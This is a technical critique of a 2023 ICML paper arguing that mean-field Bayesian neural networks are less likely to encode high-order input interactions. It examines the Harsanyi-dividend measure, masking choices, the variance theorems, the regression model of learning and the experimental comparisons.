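# The claim by Zhang Quanshi's lab that Bayesian neural networks avoid complex concepts

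## What the paper claims and how it measures a concept's complexity

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) represents each weight as a probability distribution over plausible values, whereas a standard network uses one fixed number. The distribution is wider when the training data leave more uncertainty about the weight. People mostly use BNNs to get predictions with uncertainty estimates. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2023, Ren, Deng and colleagues argued in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* that BNNs are also less likely than standard networks to encode "complex concepts", meaning joint effects of many input variables on the output.

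Qihan Ren, Huiqi Deng, Yunuo Chen, Siyu Lou and Quanshi Zhang wrote the BNN paper while at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where Zhang's lab has spent several years explaining networks through interactions between their inputs. Its measure of complexity comes from that earlier work.

The result is narrower than the title suggests. It covers only mean-field variational BNNs, the common kind that needs relatively little compute, in which each weight has its own independent Gaussian distribution. It doesn't cover BNNs that let weights correlate or that sample from the exact distribution the data imply. It also describes a tendency, not a lack of capacity. A standard network is a BNN with zero uncertainty in its weights, as the authors point out, so a BNN can in principle represent anything a standard network can. In the first public version, from February 2023, the claim was that BNNs "tend to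 ignore" complex concepts. The published abstract has the milder and more testable claim that BNNs are "less likely" than standard networks to encode complex concepts.

### How a BNN learns and predicts

Training a mean-field BNN means finding two numbers for each weight, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The training objective has two parts. One rewards fit: the procedure draws a set of weights from the current distributions, runs the data through the resulting network, and scores how probable the correct answers come out. The other is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the weight distributions have moved from a prior fixed in advance. Training minimises

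KL(weight distribution ‖ prior) − average log-probability of the data.

The paper's experiments used a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for every weight, and a single draw of weights per estimate. With this prior, the penalty for one weight is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. A standard network is the special case of a BNN where σ is zero for every weight, so training can never quite reach it. Some noise always remains on the weights, and the paper's argument is about the effects of that noise.

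To make a prediction, a BNN draws several sets of weights, each of which defines an ordinary network, and averages the networks' class probabilities. The experiments that compare interaction strengths used ten draws.

The authors argue that noisy weights act much like noise added to the inputs and lower-layer features of a standard network. They also argue that such noise most disturbs the joint effects of many variables, and that training gives little weight to effects that the noise disturbs. This argument requires a way to quantify joint effects.

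### Masking, interaction effects and order

The lab gets its number by switching parts of the input off. Take an input with n variables, which might be columns of a table, patches of an image or words of a prompt. Masking a variable means replacing its value with a reference value meant to remove its information. Write x_T for the input with only the variables in the set T left intact, and v(x_T) for the network's output on it. In the BNN paper v is the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)). The interaction effect of a set S is then

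I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T), summed over all subsets T of S.

This quantity is called the Harsanyi dividend, after the game theorist John Harsanyi, who used it to calculate what a coalition of players earns beyond what the smaller coalitions within it earn. Mathematicians call the same formula the Möbius transform.

An example with two variables, a and b, shows why the signs alternate. Suppose the network outputs 0 when both are masked, 1 when only one is visible, and 5 when both are visible.

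| Set S | Output v(x_S) | Interaction effect I(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| {a} | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| {b} | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| {a, b} | 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 |

Each variable is worth 1 by itself, which accounts for 2 of the 5. The other 3 appear only when a and b are present together, so the formula assigns them to the pair. With three variables, the formula subtracts the pairs and adds the singles back, and the signs keep alternating in this way for larger sets.

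The paper measures an interaction's complexity only by its order, which is the number of variables in its set, so {a, b} has order 2. This differs from the everyday sense of complexity. A very jagged response to one variable has order 1, and so does each term in a sum of fifty variables' separate contributions.

"Concept" is also a technical term, meaning a set of input variables with a noticeable interaction effect, whether or not a person would have a name for it. The lab often illustrates this with a bird's forehead, eyes and beak, which together form a head. In the BNN paper's image experiments, though, the variables were 12 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, picked at random from the middle of each picture, and a "concept" was any combination of those patches.

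### An identity and an empirical claim

According to the abstract, a small set of such concepts can "faithfully explain the network output". This claim combines two properties, one much better established than the other.

The first is exactness. For each of the 2ⁿ ways of masking an input, the interaction effects of all the sets still visible add up to the network's output on that masked input. In the table above, 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 gives 5. The lab calls this faithfulness and correctly presents it as a theorem, but it holds for any function, not just neural networks. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), a work on game-theoretic explanation methods, defines the transform for an arbitrary real-valued function on subsets. If someone rolled dice to fill a table with 1,024 numbers, one for each masked version of a ten-variable input, the formula would return 1,024 effects whose sums reproduce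 every number in the table. Exactness is therefore not evidence about how networks work. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure with this exact-sum property, which is a good reason to choose it over other measures.

The second property is sparsity, which means that most effects are small. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested. The lab's most recent figures come from *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026), which measured interactions in image classifiers, language models of up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier of 3D shapes. The variables were ten image patches or ten words and phrases, giving 2,048 possible effects per input, or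 nine regions for the shapes, giving 1,024. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model. The researchers then used only the 100 largest effects and a constant to predict the output on every masked version of each input. The fit had an R² of about 0.997, so those effects accounted for nearly all the variation.

These figures do not transfer directly to the BNN paper, because the 2026 study also counts OR interactions, which are active when at least one variable in the set is visible. The BNN paper uses only AND interactions, which are active only when every variable in the set is visible. Adding OR interactions changes the count considerably. If a network recognises a dog from any one of ten equally good cues, one OR interaction describes this. Using AND interactions alone takes 1,023 effects of equal size, with orders from 1 to 10 and signs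 that alternate by order.

With both types of interaction, there are about twice as many effects as outputs, so many decompositions fit. Zhang and colleagues choose one by minimising the total absolute size of the effects while matching every output within a small tolerance, an objective that favours sparse decompositions by design. The BNN paper used only AND interactions, which allow exactly one decomposition. None of the models in the 2026 study was Bayesian.

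The lab has also proved that sparsity arises under certain conditions. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes, among other things, that the network's high-order derivatives are all zero. An interaction of order s is built from derivatives of order s and above, so this assumption rules out the most complex interactions from the start. The 2026 paper makes milder assumptions, roughly that average confidence rises steadily and smoothly as more of the input becomes visible. Its bound on the number of salient interactions depends on how far positive and negative effects cancel, which the authors measured but did not derive.

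*Learning to Understand* (2024), from outside Zhang's lab, offers some support through evidence that many real-world functions are sparse in AND terms and have mostly low-order effects. Some kind of sparsity seems real, but how sparse a function is, and in which terms, depends on how one chooses to measure it.

### Objections to the measure

The outside work that bears on these choices addresses the Harsanyi dividend in general and not the BNN paper, but its points carry over.

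The most serious problem concerns the reference value. Fumagalli and colleagues compare several ways of removing a variable and show that the interactions change with the method. For a function that multiplies two variables, β·x₁·x₂, masking with fixed values b₁ and b₂ gives an interaction effect of β(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), so the effect depends on how far the mask moves each variable. Even a linear function, which has no interaction under fixed-value masking, has one if the variables are correlated and the masking method fills in the missing value from the visible one.

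The BNN paper's masks change the input unusually little. A common way to mask a variable is to replace it with its average over the dataset. The paper instead moves each variable a fixed half a standard deviation towards its average, so that all variables change by a comparable amount. A pixel two standard deviations brighter than average is still one and a half brighter after masking. Suppose a network multiplies two variables, each equal to 2, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Masking with the average attributes the whole output of 4 to the pair. Under the paper's scheme, the masked values are 1.5, and the pair gets only 0.25. Each single variable gets 0.75, and the remaining 2.25 counts as the network's output when both variables are masked. For a product of ten such variables, the tenth-order effect falls from 1,024 to about 0.001. Both kinds of network were tested with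 the same masks, so this does not by itself favour the BNN in a comparison, but a low measured order need not reflect a simple computation.

Zhang's lab had already made much the same point about other people's masks. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved that m wrong reference values break a single high-order pattern into as many as 2ᵐ patterns, and that the extra ones are of lower order. They warned specifically about masks that blur a feature without removing it. They proposed learning the reference values that give the simplest explanation with the fewest leftover effects. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the effects that survived masking or appeared because of it came to 0.80 of the original with average values and 0.12 with learned ones. Learning the values is a serious answer, but if the masks are tuned to make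 the explanation simple, its simplicity is weaker evidence about the network. The BNN paper cites this work for the practice of masking but uses the fixed half-deviation shift.

Order also depends on what counts as one variable. If sixteen pixels work together inside one patch, their joint effect has order 16 when the variables are pixels and order 1 when they are patches. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, another paper from the lab, Zheng, Deng and Zhang concede that existing methods lack theoretical guidance on how to divide up an input. They propose a way to score groups of variables that accounts for interactions crossing a group's boundary. In the BNN paper, calculating every effect among all 64 patches of a CIFAR-10 image would have taken 2⁶⁴ runs of the network, so the researchers kept 12 patches and left the other 52 masked throughout. They therefore could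 not detect any interaction that needs one of those 52.

Another objection is to building everything from ANDs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, accept that networks have sparse interactions but report that an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform failed in practice because the transform amplifies noise. An effect of order s adds and subtracts 2ˢ outputs, so if each has an independent error, the variance of the result is 2ˢ times that of a single output, or 1,024 times at order 10. Kang and colleagues switched to a Fourier transform, whose building blocks depend on whether an odd or even number of variables in a set is masked, and which does not amplify noise in this way.

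The switch changes what looks complex. For example, a tenth-order Fourier term of size 0.01, small enough to ignore, adds about 10 to the tenth-order Harsanyi dividend. It is fairly safe to compare two networks at the same order, because the factor is the same for both, but much less safe to compare the strengths of orders 2 and 10 within one network, because the factor differs between orders.

The lab has been fairly open about what remains unsettled. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, published at the same conference as the BNN paper, Li and Zhang (2023) wrote that there "still lacks a solid guarantee" that interactions represent meaningful concepts. They tested whether the same interactions recur across inputs and networks and help tell classes apart, and found that the interactions usually do. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from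 DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) still thought weak generalization made it hard to regard interactions as faithful primitive patterns.

The best evidence that interactions reflect something in the network, and are not just a way of dividing up its output, is that the same ones recur across inputs. In the August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues took a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, used nine facial parts as the variables, and listed the 100 interactions that were most often salient across 50 photographs. The list covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average photograph. For 3D models of motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. Chance would not produce this regularity. They acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are only one possible way to represent what a network does, and that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" the network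 computes.

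## From noisy weights to unstable high-order interactions

Interaction effects describe how a network's output depends on its inputs, but a BNN's noise is on its weights. To connect the two, Ren and colleagues first replace the BNN with a standard network that has noise on its inputs and features (the numbers each layer passes to the next). They support this replacement with measurements rather than a theorem. They then prove results about how such noise affects interactions of different orders.

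### Replacing the BNN with a surrogate network

The surrogate network has the same architecture as the BNN, and each of its weights equals the mean of the corresponding BNN weight. The researchers add Gaussian noise to its input and to the features of its lower layers. They then only need to choose the noise variances, one for each input variable and each feature.

They choose the noise variances one layer at a time. First they adjust the noise on the input to bring the distribution of the surrogate's first-layer features as close as possible to the BNN's. They again measure the mismatch with the KL divergence, which is zero only for a perfect match. They then freeze the input variances, adjust the noise on the first-layer features to match the second layer, and continue to the last layer.

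The test used four BNNs. A five-layer fully connected network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, classified images from CIFAR-10. The other two were eight-layer fully connected networks for tables of census and TV news data. The mismatch in the last layer was as follows.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Census | TV news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate network | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
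| Crude baseline | 21.38 | 19.68 | 4.79 | 4.50 |

The baseline gives every feature in the layer the same Gaussian, with a mean and variance computed over all the features together. This is easy to beat because features differ in their averages, and the surrogate should get most of those right just by using the BNN's mean weights. A surrogate with the same amount of noise everywhere would have been a harder comparison and would have shown how much the fitted variances contribute. For a sense of scale, if the BNN's Gaussian has the same mean as the surrogate's but twice the variance, the divergence is about 0.15.

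Ren and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the features do not have Gaussian distributions in either network. To make the divergence computable, they approximated both distributions with Gaussians and ignored any dependence between features. The low errors therefore show that the surrogate roughly reproduces each feature's mean and variance.

The dependence they ignored differs between the two networks even in the first layer. Each first-layer neuron in a BNN has its own independent weights, so for a fixed input the neurons fluctuate independently. In the surrogate, all these neurons receive the same noisy input, so their fluctuations are generally correlated.

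The two kinds of noise also respond differently to masking. Weight noise multiplies the input, so its effect on a first-layer neuron grows or shrinks when a mask changes the input's values. Input noise of a fixed variance contributes the same amount whatever the input is. An interaction effect combines the outputs on many masked inputs, so its variance depends on how the noise on one masked input relates to the noise on another. Input noise can therefore match weight noise well on each input separately and still give the interaction effect a different variance.

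### From input noise to a variance formula

Noise on several layers at once is hard to analyse, so the theorems cover noise on the inputs of a single layer. The paper justifies this by noting that noise on one layer's output is also noise on the next layer's input. That is true, but for any layer after the first, the variables in the theorems are hidden features, not parts of the image or table. One hidden feature can depend on every input variable, so we can infer little about an interaction's order among inputs from its order among features.

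The proofs rely on the half-deviation masks described earlier. Variable i has an actual value x_i and a reference value r_i, which always differ by τ = 0.5. This makes (x_i − r_i)/τ exactly +1 or −1 before noise is added, which simplifies the algebra.

A footnote says that a mask should not move a value past the variable's average, but ignores this case as uncommon. It isn't uncommon at τ = 0.5, because 38% of a normally distributed variable's values lie within half a standard deviation of the average.

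Lemma 2.1 rewrites the interaction effect using a Taylor expansion, which expresses a smooth function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives at one point. Here the point is the fully masked input, and each term is a coefficient times a product of powers of (x_i − r_i). Masking variable i sets x_i to its reference value r_i, so every term containing that variable becomes zero. The effect I(S) is therefore the sum of the terms that contain all the variables in S and no others. For the function 3a + 2ab + a²b, with reference values of 0, the interaction between a and b is 2ab + a²b.

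The lemma holds for functions that equal their Taylor series, which the paper's networks generally do not. They use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so their raw scores are made of linear pieces joined at kinks. For example, in the function max(0, a + b − 1.5), suppose a and b both have a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. Masking gives the pair an interaction effect of 0.5, but the Taylor expansion around the masked point gives 0, because the function is constant near that point. The theorems that follow are best read as results about a smooth approximation to the network.

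Theorem 2.2 keeps only the simplest term for each set, in which every variable has a power of 1. Let U be the interaction effect without noise, and add independent Gaussian noise ε_i with standard deviation σ to each input variable. The effect becomes

I(S) = U × the product of (1 ± ε_i/τ) over all variables in S.

Each factor in the product has a mean of 1 and a variance of (σ/τ)², so its average square is 1 + (σ/τ)². Because the factors are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, which is 1. In the same way, the average square of the product is (1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S|, where |S| is the order. Variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, so

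variance of I(S) = U² × [(1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S| − 1].

The proof ignores noise larger than τ, which is safe at the paper's settings because such noise would be ten standard deviations out.

The order appears as an exponent, and the authors conclude that variance grows exponentially with order. But in their noise experiment, σ is 0.05 and τ is 0.5, so (σ/τ)² is only 0.01.

| Order | Value of the bracket | Value if growth were linear |
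|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 12 | 0.127 | 0.120 |

The growth is almost linear over the orders that the image experiments could measure, but it is still substantial. The typical fluctuation rises from 10% of the effect at order 1 to 36% at order 12. The exponential shape becomes obvious only with much larger noise. If σ equalled τ, the bracket would be 2^|S| − 1, which is 4,095 at order 12. But then about a third of the noise values would exceed τ, and the proof assumes that almost none do. The formula could be steeper for some BNNs, because the noise that best imitates a BNN's weight uncertainty need not have a σ of 0.05.

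Theorem 2.3 gives the mean and variance of terms with higher powers, and Theorem 2.4 compares a term with a larger one that adds more variables and leaves the existing powers alone. It proves that the larger term's variance divided by the smaller term's is more than

the product of (mean of (1 + ε_i/τ)^π_i)² over the added variables,

where π_i is the power of variable i. The paper describes this too as exponential growth. But when every power is 1, each factor in the bound is also 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the variance increases. When every added variable has a power of 2, each one contributes a factor of about 1.02, and eleven of them guarantee growth of 24%.

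The bound is weak partly because of a simplification in the proof. One line gives the exact variance of the larger term, which increases 12.7-fold from order 1 to order 12 when all powers equal 1. The next line drops the part that accounts for most of this increase.

A complete interaction effect is a weighted sum of many such terms. The paper extends the result to the whole effect on the grounds that the weights are "usually chaotic", so the effect's sensitivity should "roughly" follow the same pattern. This is plausible but isn't a proof. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), a related paper from the lab, argues that terms for the same set are roughly positively correlated under noise. Their fluctuations then add up if the weights have the same sign and partly cancel if the signs differ. The theorems don't cover how the weights change with order,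 which could easily matter more than the bracket.

### Why the measured variance grows faster

Ren and colleagues also measured the instability directly, in the same four combinations of architecture and dataset. In one experiment, they added noise with σ = 0.05 to the inputs and computed the variance of each interaction effect. In the other, they repeatedly drew weights from a trained BNN's distributions and computed the variance across draws. They averaged the variances over inputs and all sets of the same order. In both experiments, the average variance rose roughly exponentially with order.

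The second experiment matters more for the claim about BNNs because it doesn't need the surrogate. It shows that real weight noise makes high-order effects vary more, at least in these small networks. The related paper from the lab found a similar exponential rise in tests with input noise.

The theorem predicts the increase with order in these results, but not the shape of that increase. At σ = 0.05, the theorem's bracketed term grows about 13-fold between orders 1 and 12, in nearly equal steps, so something else must account for the exponential growth in the input-noise experiment. There are at least three possible explanations.

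High-order effects might simply be larger than low-order ones. The variance in Theorem 2.2 is proportional to U², so if the typical effect were ten times as large at order 12 as at order 1, its variance would be about 1,270 times as large. The lab's view that most interactions are close to zero makes this less likely, because the averages include every set of a given order and a near-zero effect has almost no variance under the formula, though a few very large effects could still dominate the average.

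Higher-power Taylor terms could also contribute. If every variable had a power of 3, the variance of a single term would grow about 38-fold between orders 1 and 12 at the paper's settings, which is faster than in the simplest case but still modest. Steep growth would require much higher powers or coefficients that increase with order.

The third candidate is the Harsanyi dividend's alternating sum, which multiplies the variance of independent output noise by 2^|S|. The resulting variance would be 2,048 times larger at order 12 than at order 1 for any function, however simple. The instability would then come from how the lab measures interactions, not from complexity in the network.

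This calculation covers an extreme case. In the paper's experiments, the masked versions of an input share the same noise or the same draw of weights, so their outputs fluctuate together to some degree. Noise that adds the same amount to every output cancels completely, because the formula has equal numbers of plus and minus signs.

In a simple model, the noise in the outputs on two masked inputs has correlation ρ when the masks differ in one variable, ρ² when they differ in two, and so on. The variance of the interaction effect is then (2(1 − ρ))^|S| times the variance of one output. With each added variable, it doubles if ρ is 0, stays constant if ρ is 0.5, and falls by four-fifths if ρ is 0.9. The half-deviation masks change the input so little that a high correlation seems likely.

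Even so, a small independent part can dominate at high orders. If 99% of the output variance is common to all masks and 1% is independent, the common part cancels, but an effect of order 12 still has 41 times the variance of a single output. Kinks in a ReLU network could produce such an independent part, since the same noise may push one masked input across a kink but not another. Finding out how much this matters would require measuring how the noise correlates across masks.

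The lab has since used the 2^|S| calculation itself in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2024), which studies how interactions change during training. The paper's first lemma assumes independent Gaussian noise on every masked output and derives a variance of 2^|S|σ², where σ² is now the variance of the output noise. The paper builds its theory on this formula rather than the one in Theorem 2.2, and cites the BNN paper's measurements as evidence that variance grows exponentially.

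The measurements fit exponential growth, but they don't show that the noise is independent across masks. The 2024 theory also assumes that the noise on different interactions is independent, which doesn't follow from its lemma. For example, the formulas for the effects of {a} and {b} both subtract the output on the fully masked input, so an error in that output changes both effects.

Other evidence also suggests that errors in single outputs matter in practice. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report that small noise in the output can significantly change the interactions. To reduce this problem, they let the extraction procedure adjust each masked output by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input. A tenth-order AND effect combines 1,024 outputs, so in the worst case these adjustments could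 shift it by 41 times that difference. The procedure chooses the adjustments that give the sparsest explanation, which shrinks effects. In their test on one network, limits of 3%, 4% and 5% gave almost the same interactions.

### The scale problem in relative stability

Large effects normally vary by larger amounts, so a larger variance doesn't by itself make an effect less reliable. The BNN paper therefore also reports relative stability, which it defines as the absolute mean of an interaction effect divided by its variance. This ratio fell roughly exponentially with order, both under input noise and when the researchers sampled the BNN's weights.

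Dividing by the variance doesn't remove the effect of size. Suppose one interaction has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Both typically vary by 10%. Their relative stabilities are 1/0.01 = 100 and 10/1 = 10, so the larger one looks ten times less stable. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten would also divide every relative stability by ten, without changing the network's sensitivity to noise.

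Under Theorem 2.2, relative stability is 1 divided by the product of |U| and the bracket. If it falls as order rises, the higher-order interactions may be more sensitive, larger, or both. The measured rise in variance is ambiguous in the same way, so the two results do not independently confirm that high-order interactions are more fragile.

Cheng and colleagues used a better measure, an interaction's absolute mean divided by its standard deviation. In the example above, it gives 10 for both interactions. They added input noise with σ = 0.02 to image and text classifiers and counted only interactions larger than 5% of the strongest one. Stability by this measure also fell as the order rose, so the size of the interactions alone doesn't explain the pattern.

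They also checked whether high-order interactions merely receive noisier inputs. For each set of image patches, they divided the size of the noise by the size of the signal, and the median ratio was about the same at every order. This rules out noisier inputs as the explanation, but not amplification by the alternating sum, which happens after the network produces its outputs.

The result also does not establish an exponential decline. Theorem 2.2 implies that, with the BNN paper's settings, the better measure falls from 10 at order 1 to 3.1 at order 10, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the order. Cheng and colleagues did not test any Bayesian neural networks. The published evidence on weight noise in BNNs is still the variance and the size-dependent stability score. Dividing each variance by the square of the corresponding mean effect would have given a clearer answer.

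## From unstable interactions to weakly learned ones

An interaction can be unstable under noise and still be useful enough for a network to rely on. In the last step of the proof, Ren and colleagues link instability to learning by treating training as a small regression problem.

### Learning as a least-squares fit

They split each interaction effect into a coefficient U_S, which is the effect on the clean input, and an activation C_S, which measures how much of that effect remains when the input changes. The activation is 1 on the clean input and 0 if a mask covers any variable in S. Under noise it fluctuates. The output becomes a weighted sum of activations, and training picks the coefficients that minimise

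average over the noise of (y* − Σ U_S · C_S)²,

where y* is the correct output for one particular input.

Ren and colleagues assume that the activations vary independently of each other, and solve the problem with determinants. There is a shorter route. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives

(variance of C_S) × U_S = (mean of C_S) × (y* − average output).

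The last bracket is the same for every interaction, so each coefficient is proportional to the mean of its activation divided by the variance (Theorem 2.5). An appendix to *Bayesian Neural Networks Tend to Ignore Complex and Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2023), the first public version of the paper, confirms the result on a synthetic regression with 30 independent, normally distributed activations. This checks the algebra but not the assumption of independence, which was built into the data.

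The regression is a limited model of learning because it covers only one input. The full decomposition of the output also contains a constant, the output on the fully masked input, which the noise doesn't affect. If the regression included this constant, it alone would match y* perfectly and every interaction would get a coefficient of zero. A real network can't rely on a constant alone, because different inputs need different outputs. Those differences determine which interactions a task requires, but the theorem doesn't include them.

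Theorem 2.6 is meant to connect the activations to the relative stability the researchers had measured for whole interaction effects. Since an effect is U_S times the activation C_S, the activation's mean-to-variance ratio equals |U_S| times the effect's relative stability. Replacing |U_S| with its smallest and largest values over all interactions gives a lower and an upper bound on the activation's ratio. Both bounds fall as the order rises, and the researchers infer that the ratio, which lies between them, falls too.

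That inference holds only if the bounds are close together, but the lab's own sparsity results imply they are far apart. If most coefficients are near zero and a few are large, the lower bound is close to zero and the upper bound is far too high for most interactions. With coefficients between 0.001 and 10, the bounds differ by a factor of 10,000, so the ratio could easily rise with order while both bounds fall.

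For the simplest Taylor terms, the variance formula in Theorem 2.2 applies directly to the activation, whose mean is 1. At the paper's noise level, σ/τ = 0.1, the mean-to-variance ratio falls from 100 at order 1 to 9.6 at order 10, which is a large drop but not an exponential one. The result is less clear for higher-power terms, because their activation depends on the network's derivatives, which training changes along with the coefficients.

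### Competition between substitutes

Suppose the target is 1 and two interactions could supply it, one of order 1 and one of order 10, with independent noise. When every activation has a mean of 1, the fitted coefficient is

(1/variance) ÷ (1 + the sum of 1/variance over all available interactions).

The simple, order-1 interaction gets 100/110.6, or about 0.90, and the order-10 interaction gets 9.6/110.6, or about 0.09.

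Without the order-1 interaction, the order-10 interaction gets 9.6/10.6, or about 0.91. Its noise is the same as before, but it no longer competes with a steadier interaction. The theorem therefore gives a reason for a noisy network to rely on a simple cue rather than a complex one when either would do. It doesn't show that noise prevents a network from learning a complex interaction that the task requires. For example, if the right answer depends on whether an odd or even number of ten switches is on, no smaller set of switches gives any information about the answer, so the network has no simpler cue to use.

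Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues write in their introduction that a BNN must reduce its weight uncertainty to some extent if the task requires complex concepts. In the example, halving the noise raises the single order-10 coefficient from 0.91 to 0.98. Halving the standard deviation of one weight adds at most 0.69 to the KL penalty in the training objective. This penalty doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, but the total loss from a poor fit does, so with more data the objective more strongly favors reducing the noise when that improves the fit. The tendency the paper describes should therefore weaken as data accumulates, though its experiments don't vary the amount of data.

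### Overlapping interactions

The paper justifies independence on the grounds that two interactions "usually have little overlap in most cases". This is reasonable for small sets drawn from many variables, but it fails for the complex interactions that the paper is about. Among the 12 variables used in the image experiments, any two sets of order 10 share at least eight, and two random sets of order 6 share three on average. Noise on a shared variable changes both activations, so they are not independent.

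We can keep the paper's loss and its simplest activations, drop only the independence assumption, and solve the regression exactly. The solution then depends heavily on which sets are available.

| Available interactions | Order-1 coefficient | Order-10 coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One of each order, independent | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Order 10 only | none | 0.91 |
| One of each order, the smaller set inside the larger | 0.99 | 0 |
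| All 1,023 non-empty sets of ten variables | 0.99 | −0.91 |

In the nested case, the order-10 activation is the order-1 activation multiplied by nine more noisy factors. It adds only noise, so the best fit drops it completely, and the paper's conclusion holds even more strongly than the theorem predicts.

The last row shows the opposite. The exact coefficients alternate in sign, and their size is 1/1.01^|S|, which barely falls between orders 1 and 10. The theorem's formula would make the order-10 coefficient about a tenth of the order-1 coefficients. The exact high-order coefficients stay large because overlapping interactions share noise, which can cancel when they are combined. With two variables whose noise is δ_a and δ_b as a fraction of τ, the activations are 1 + δ_a, 1 + δ_b and their product. Adding the first two and subtracting the product leaves 1 − δ_aδ_b. If the noise on each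 variable is typically 10%, the error of the combination is typically 1%.

These coefficients follow nearly the same pattern that AND interactions need to describe an OR, as in the earlier example of the dog with ten cues. Relying on redundant cues is a sensible way to cope with noise, but it looks extremely complex in the lab's AND-only measure. The last row is an extreme case, because a network with only a few salient interactions wouldn't have all 1,023 sets available. But it shows that the independence assumption can determine the result.

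### Three comparisons of trained networks

The experiments test the conclusion without relying on the regression. Ren and colleagues measured interaction strength at each order as the average absolute effect over all sets of that order and over inputs. They then compared BNNs with standard networks in three ways.

| Standard network | BNN | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the trained BNN's mean weights | Trained normally | Noise at prediction time |
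| Trained normally | Uses the standard network's weights as its means, with added variances | Noise at prediction time |
| Trained separately | Trained separately to the same training accuracy | The whole training process |

For the second comparison, they gave all weights in a layer the same variance, equal to the average for that layer in the BNN they had already trained. The first two comparisons used the same four pairs of architecture and dataset as the test of the surrogate network. According to the figure's caption, the third used only LeNet on CIFAR-10, at training accuracies of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%.

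For images, the variables were again 12 central patches. For BNNs, the researchers averaged the class probabilities over ten weight draws before taking the log-odds. High-order interactions were weaker in the BNN in every comparison, and the paper calls them "much weaker".

Only the third comparison tests learning. The first is between a BNN and the network formed from its mean weights, so both come from the same training run. If noise during training had kept the BNN from learning complex interactions, the mean-weight network would lack them too, but its high-order interactions are stronger than the BNN's. The BNN's are weaker because its weights fluctuate at prediction time. In the second comparison, the BNN was never trained with noise.

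Theorem 2.2 doesn't predict the drop in these two comparisons either, because in its simple model noise makes an interaction effect vary but leaves its average unchanged. Something else must lower the strength, possibly smoothing. Averaging a wavy function over noise flattens the waves, and it flattens a product of several waves more. If the output contains a product of cosines, each completing a cycle over 0.63 standard deviations of its variable, noise with σ = 0.05 shrinks a single cosine by 12% and a product of ten by 71%. Smoothing would be a real effect of noise on complex interactions, but different from the one in the proof.

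The third comparison is closest to the paper's claim but has the least data, covering only one small architecture and one dataset. The paper mentions no repeated training runs, so it's unclear how much the result depends on the random seed. The four accuracy levels could be checkpoints from a single pair of runs, which would be much weaker evidence than four independent pairs.

Matching the networks on training accuracy is a sensible control because the mix of interactions changes a lot during training, even in standard networks. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) describes an untrained network as having mostly medium-order interactions. Training first removes medium- and high-order interactions, then adds interactions of gradually increasing order as a gap appears between training and test loss. In their later theory of these dynamics,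 Ren and colleagues attribute the second phase to falling noise in the parameters, which applies the BNN paper's idea to ordinary training. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) also reports that interaction strength declines with order at the end of the first phase, before overfitting begins. A BNN and a standard network with the same accuracy could still be at different points in this process. Comparing them at the same gap between training and test loss would help to rule that out.

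### Confidence and underfitting

The measured gap could also come from differences in confidence. Interaction effects are sums and differences of log-odds, so halving every log-odds value halves every interaction effect, whatever its order. BNNs tend to give less extreme probabilities, partly because they average predictions over several weight draws. Suppose nine of ten draws give the correct class a probability of 0.999 and the tenth gives it 0.5. The average probability is 0.949, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.9, while the average of the ten log-odds is 6.2.

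This flattening is strongest for confident outputs, so it doesn't rescale all interactions by the same factor. It could weaken high-order interactions more than low-order ones, or create new high-order effects, depending on which masked inputs the network is confident about. Comparing the log-odds of the average with the average of the log-odds would show how much the flattening matters.

Matching networks on accuracy doesn't remove differences in confidence. Two networks can both classify 75% of the training images correctly while one typically gives the right class a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.6. The log-odds of the right class are then 4.6 and 0.4, an elevenfold difference.

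The KL penalty could produce such a difference by making the BNN underfit, because it pulls every mean towards 0 and every standard deviation towards 1, whether or not that suits the task. Ren and colleagues cite work in which carefully designed priors improved BNNs, which suggests that the standard prior they used can limit a network's performance. A BNN that fits its data less closely could have weaker interactions of every order, not just weaker complex ones.

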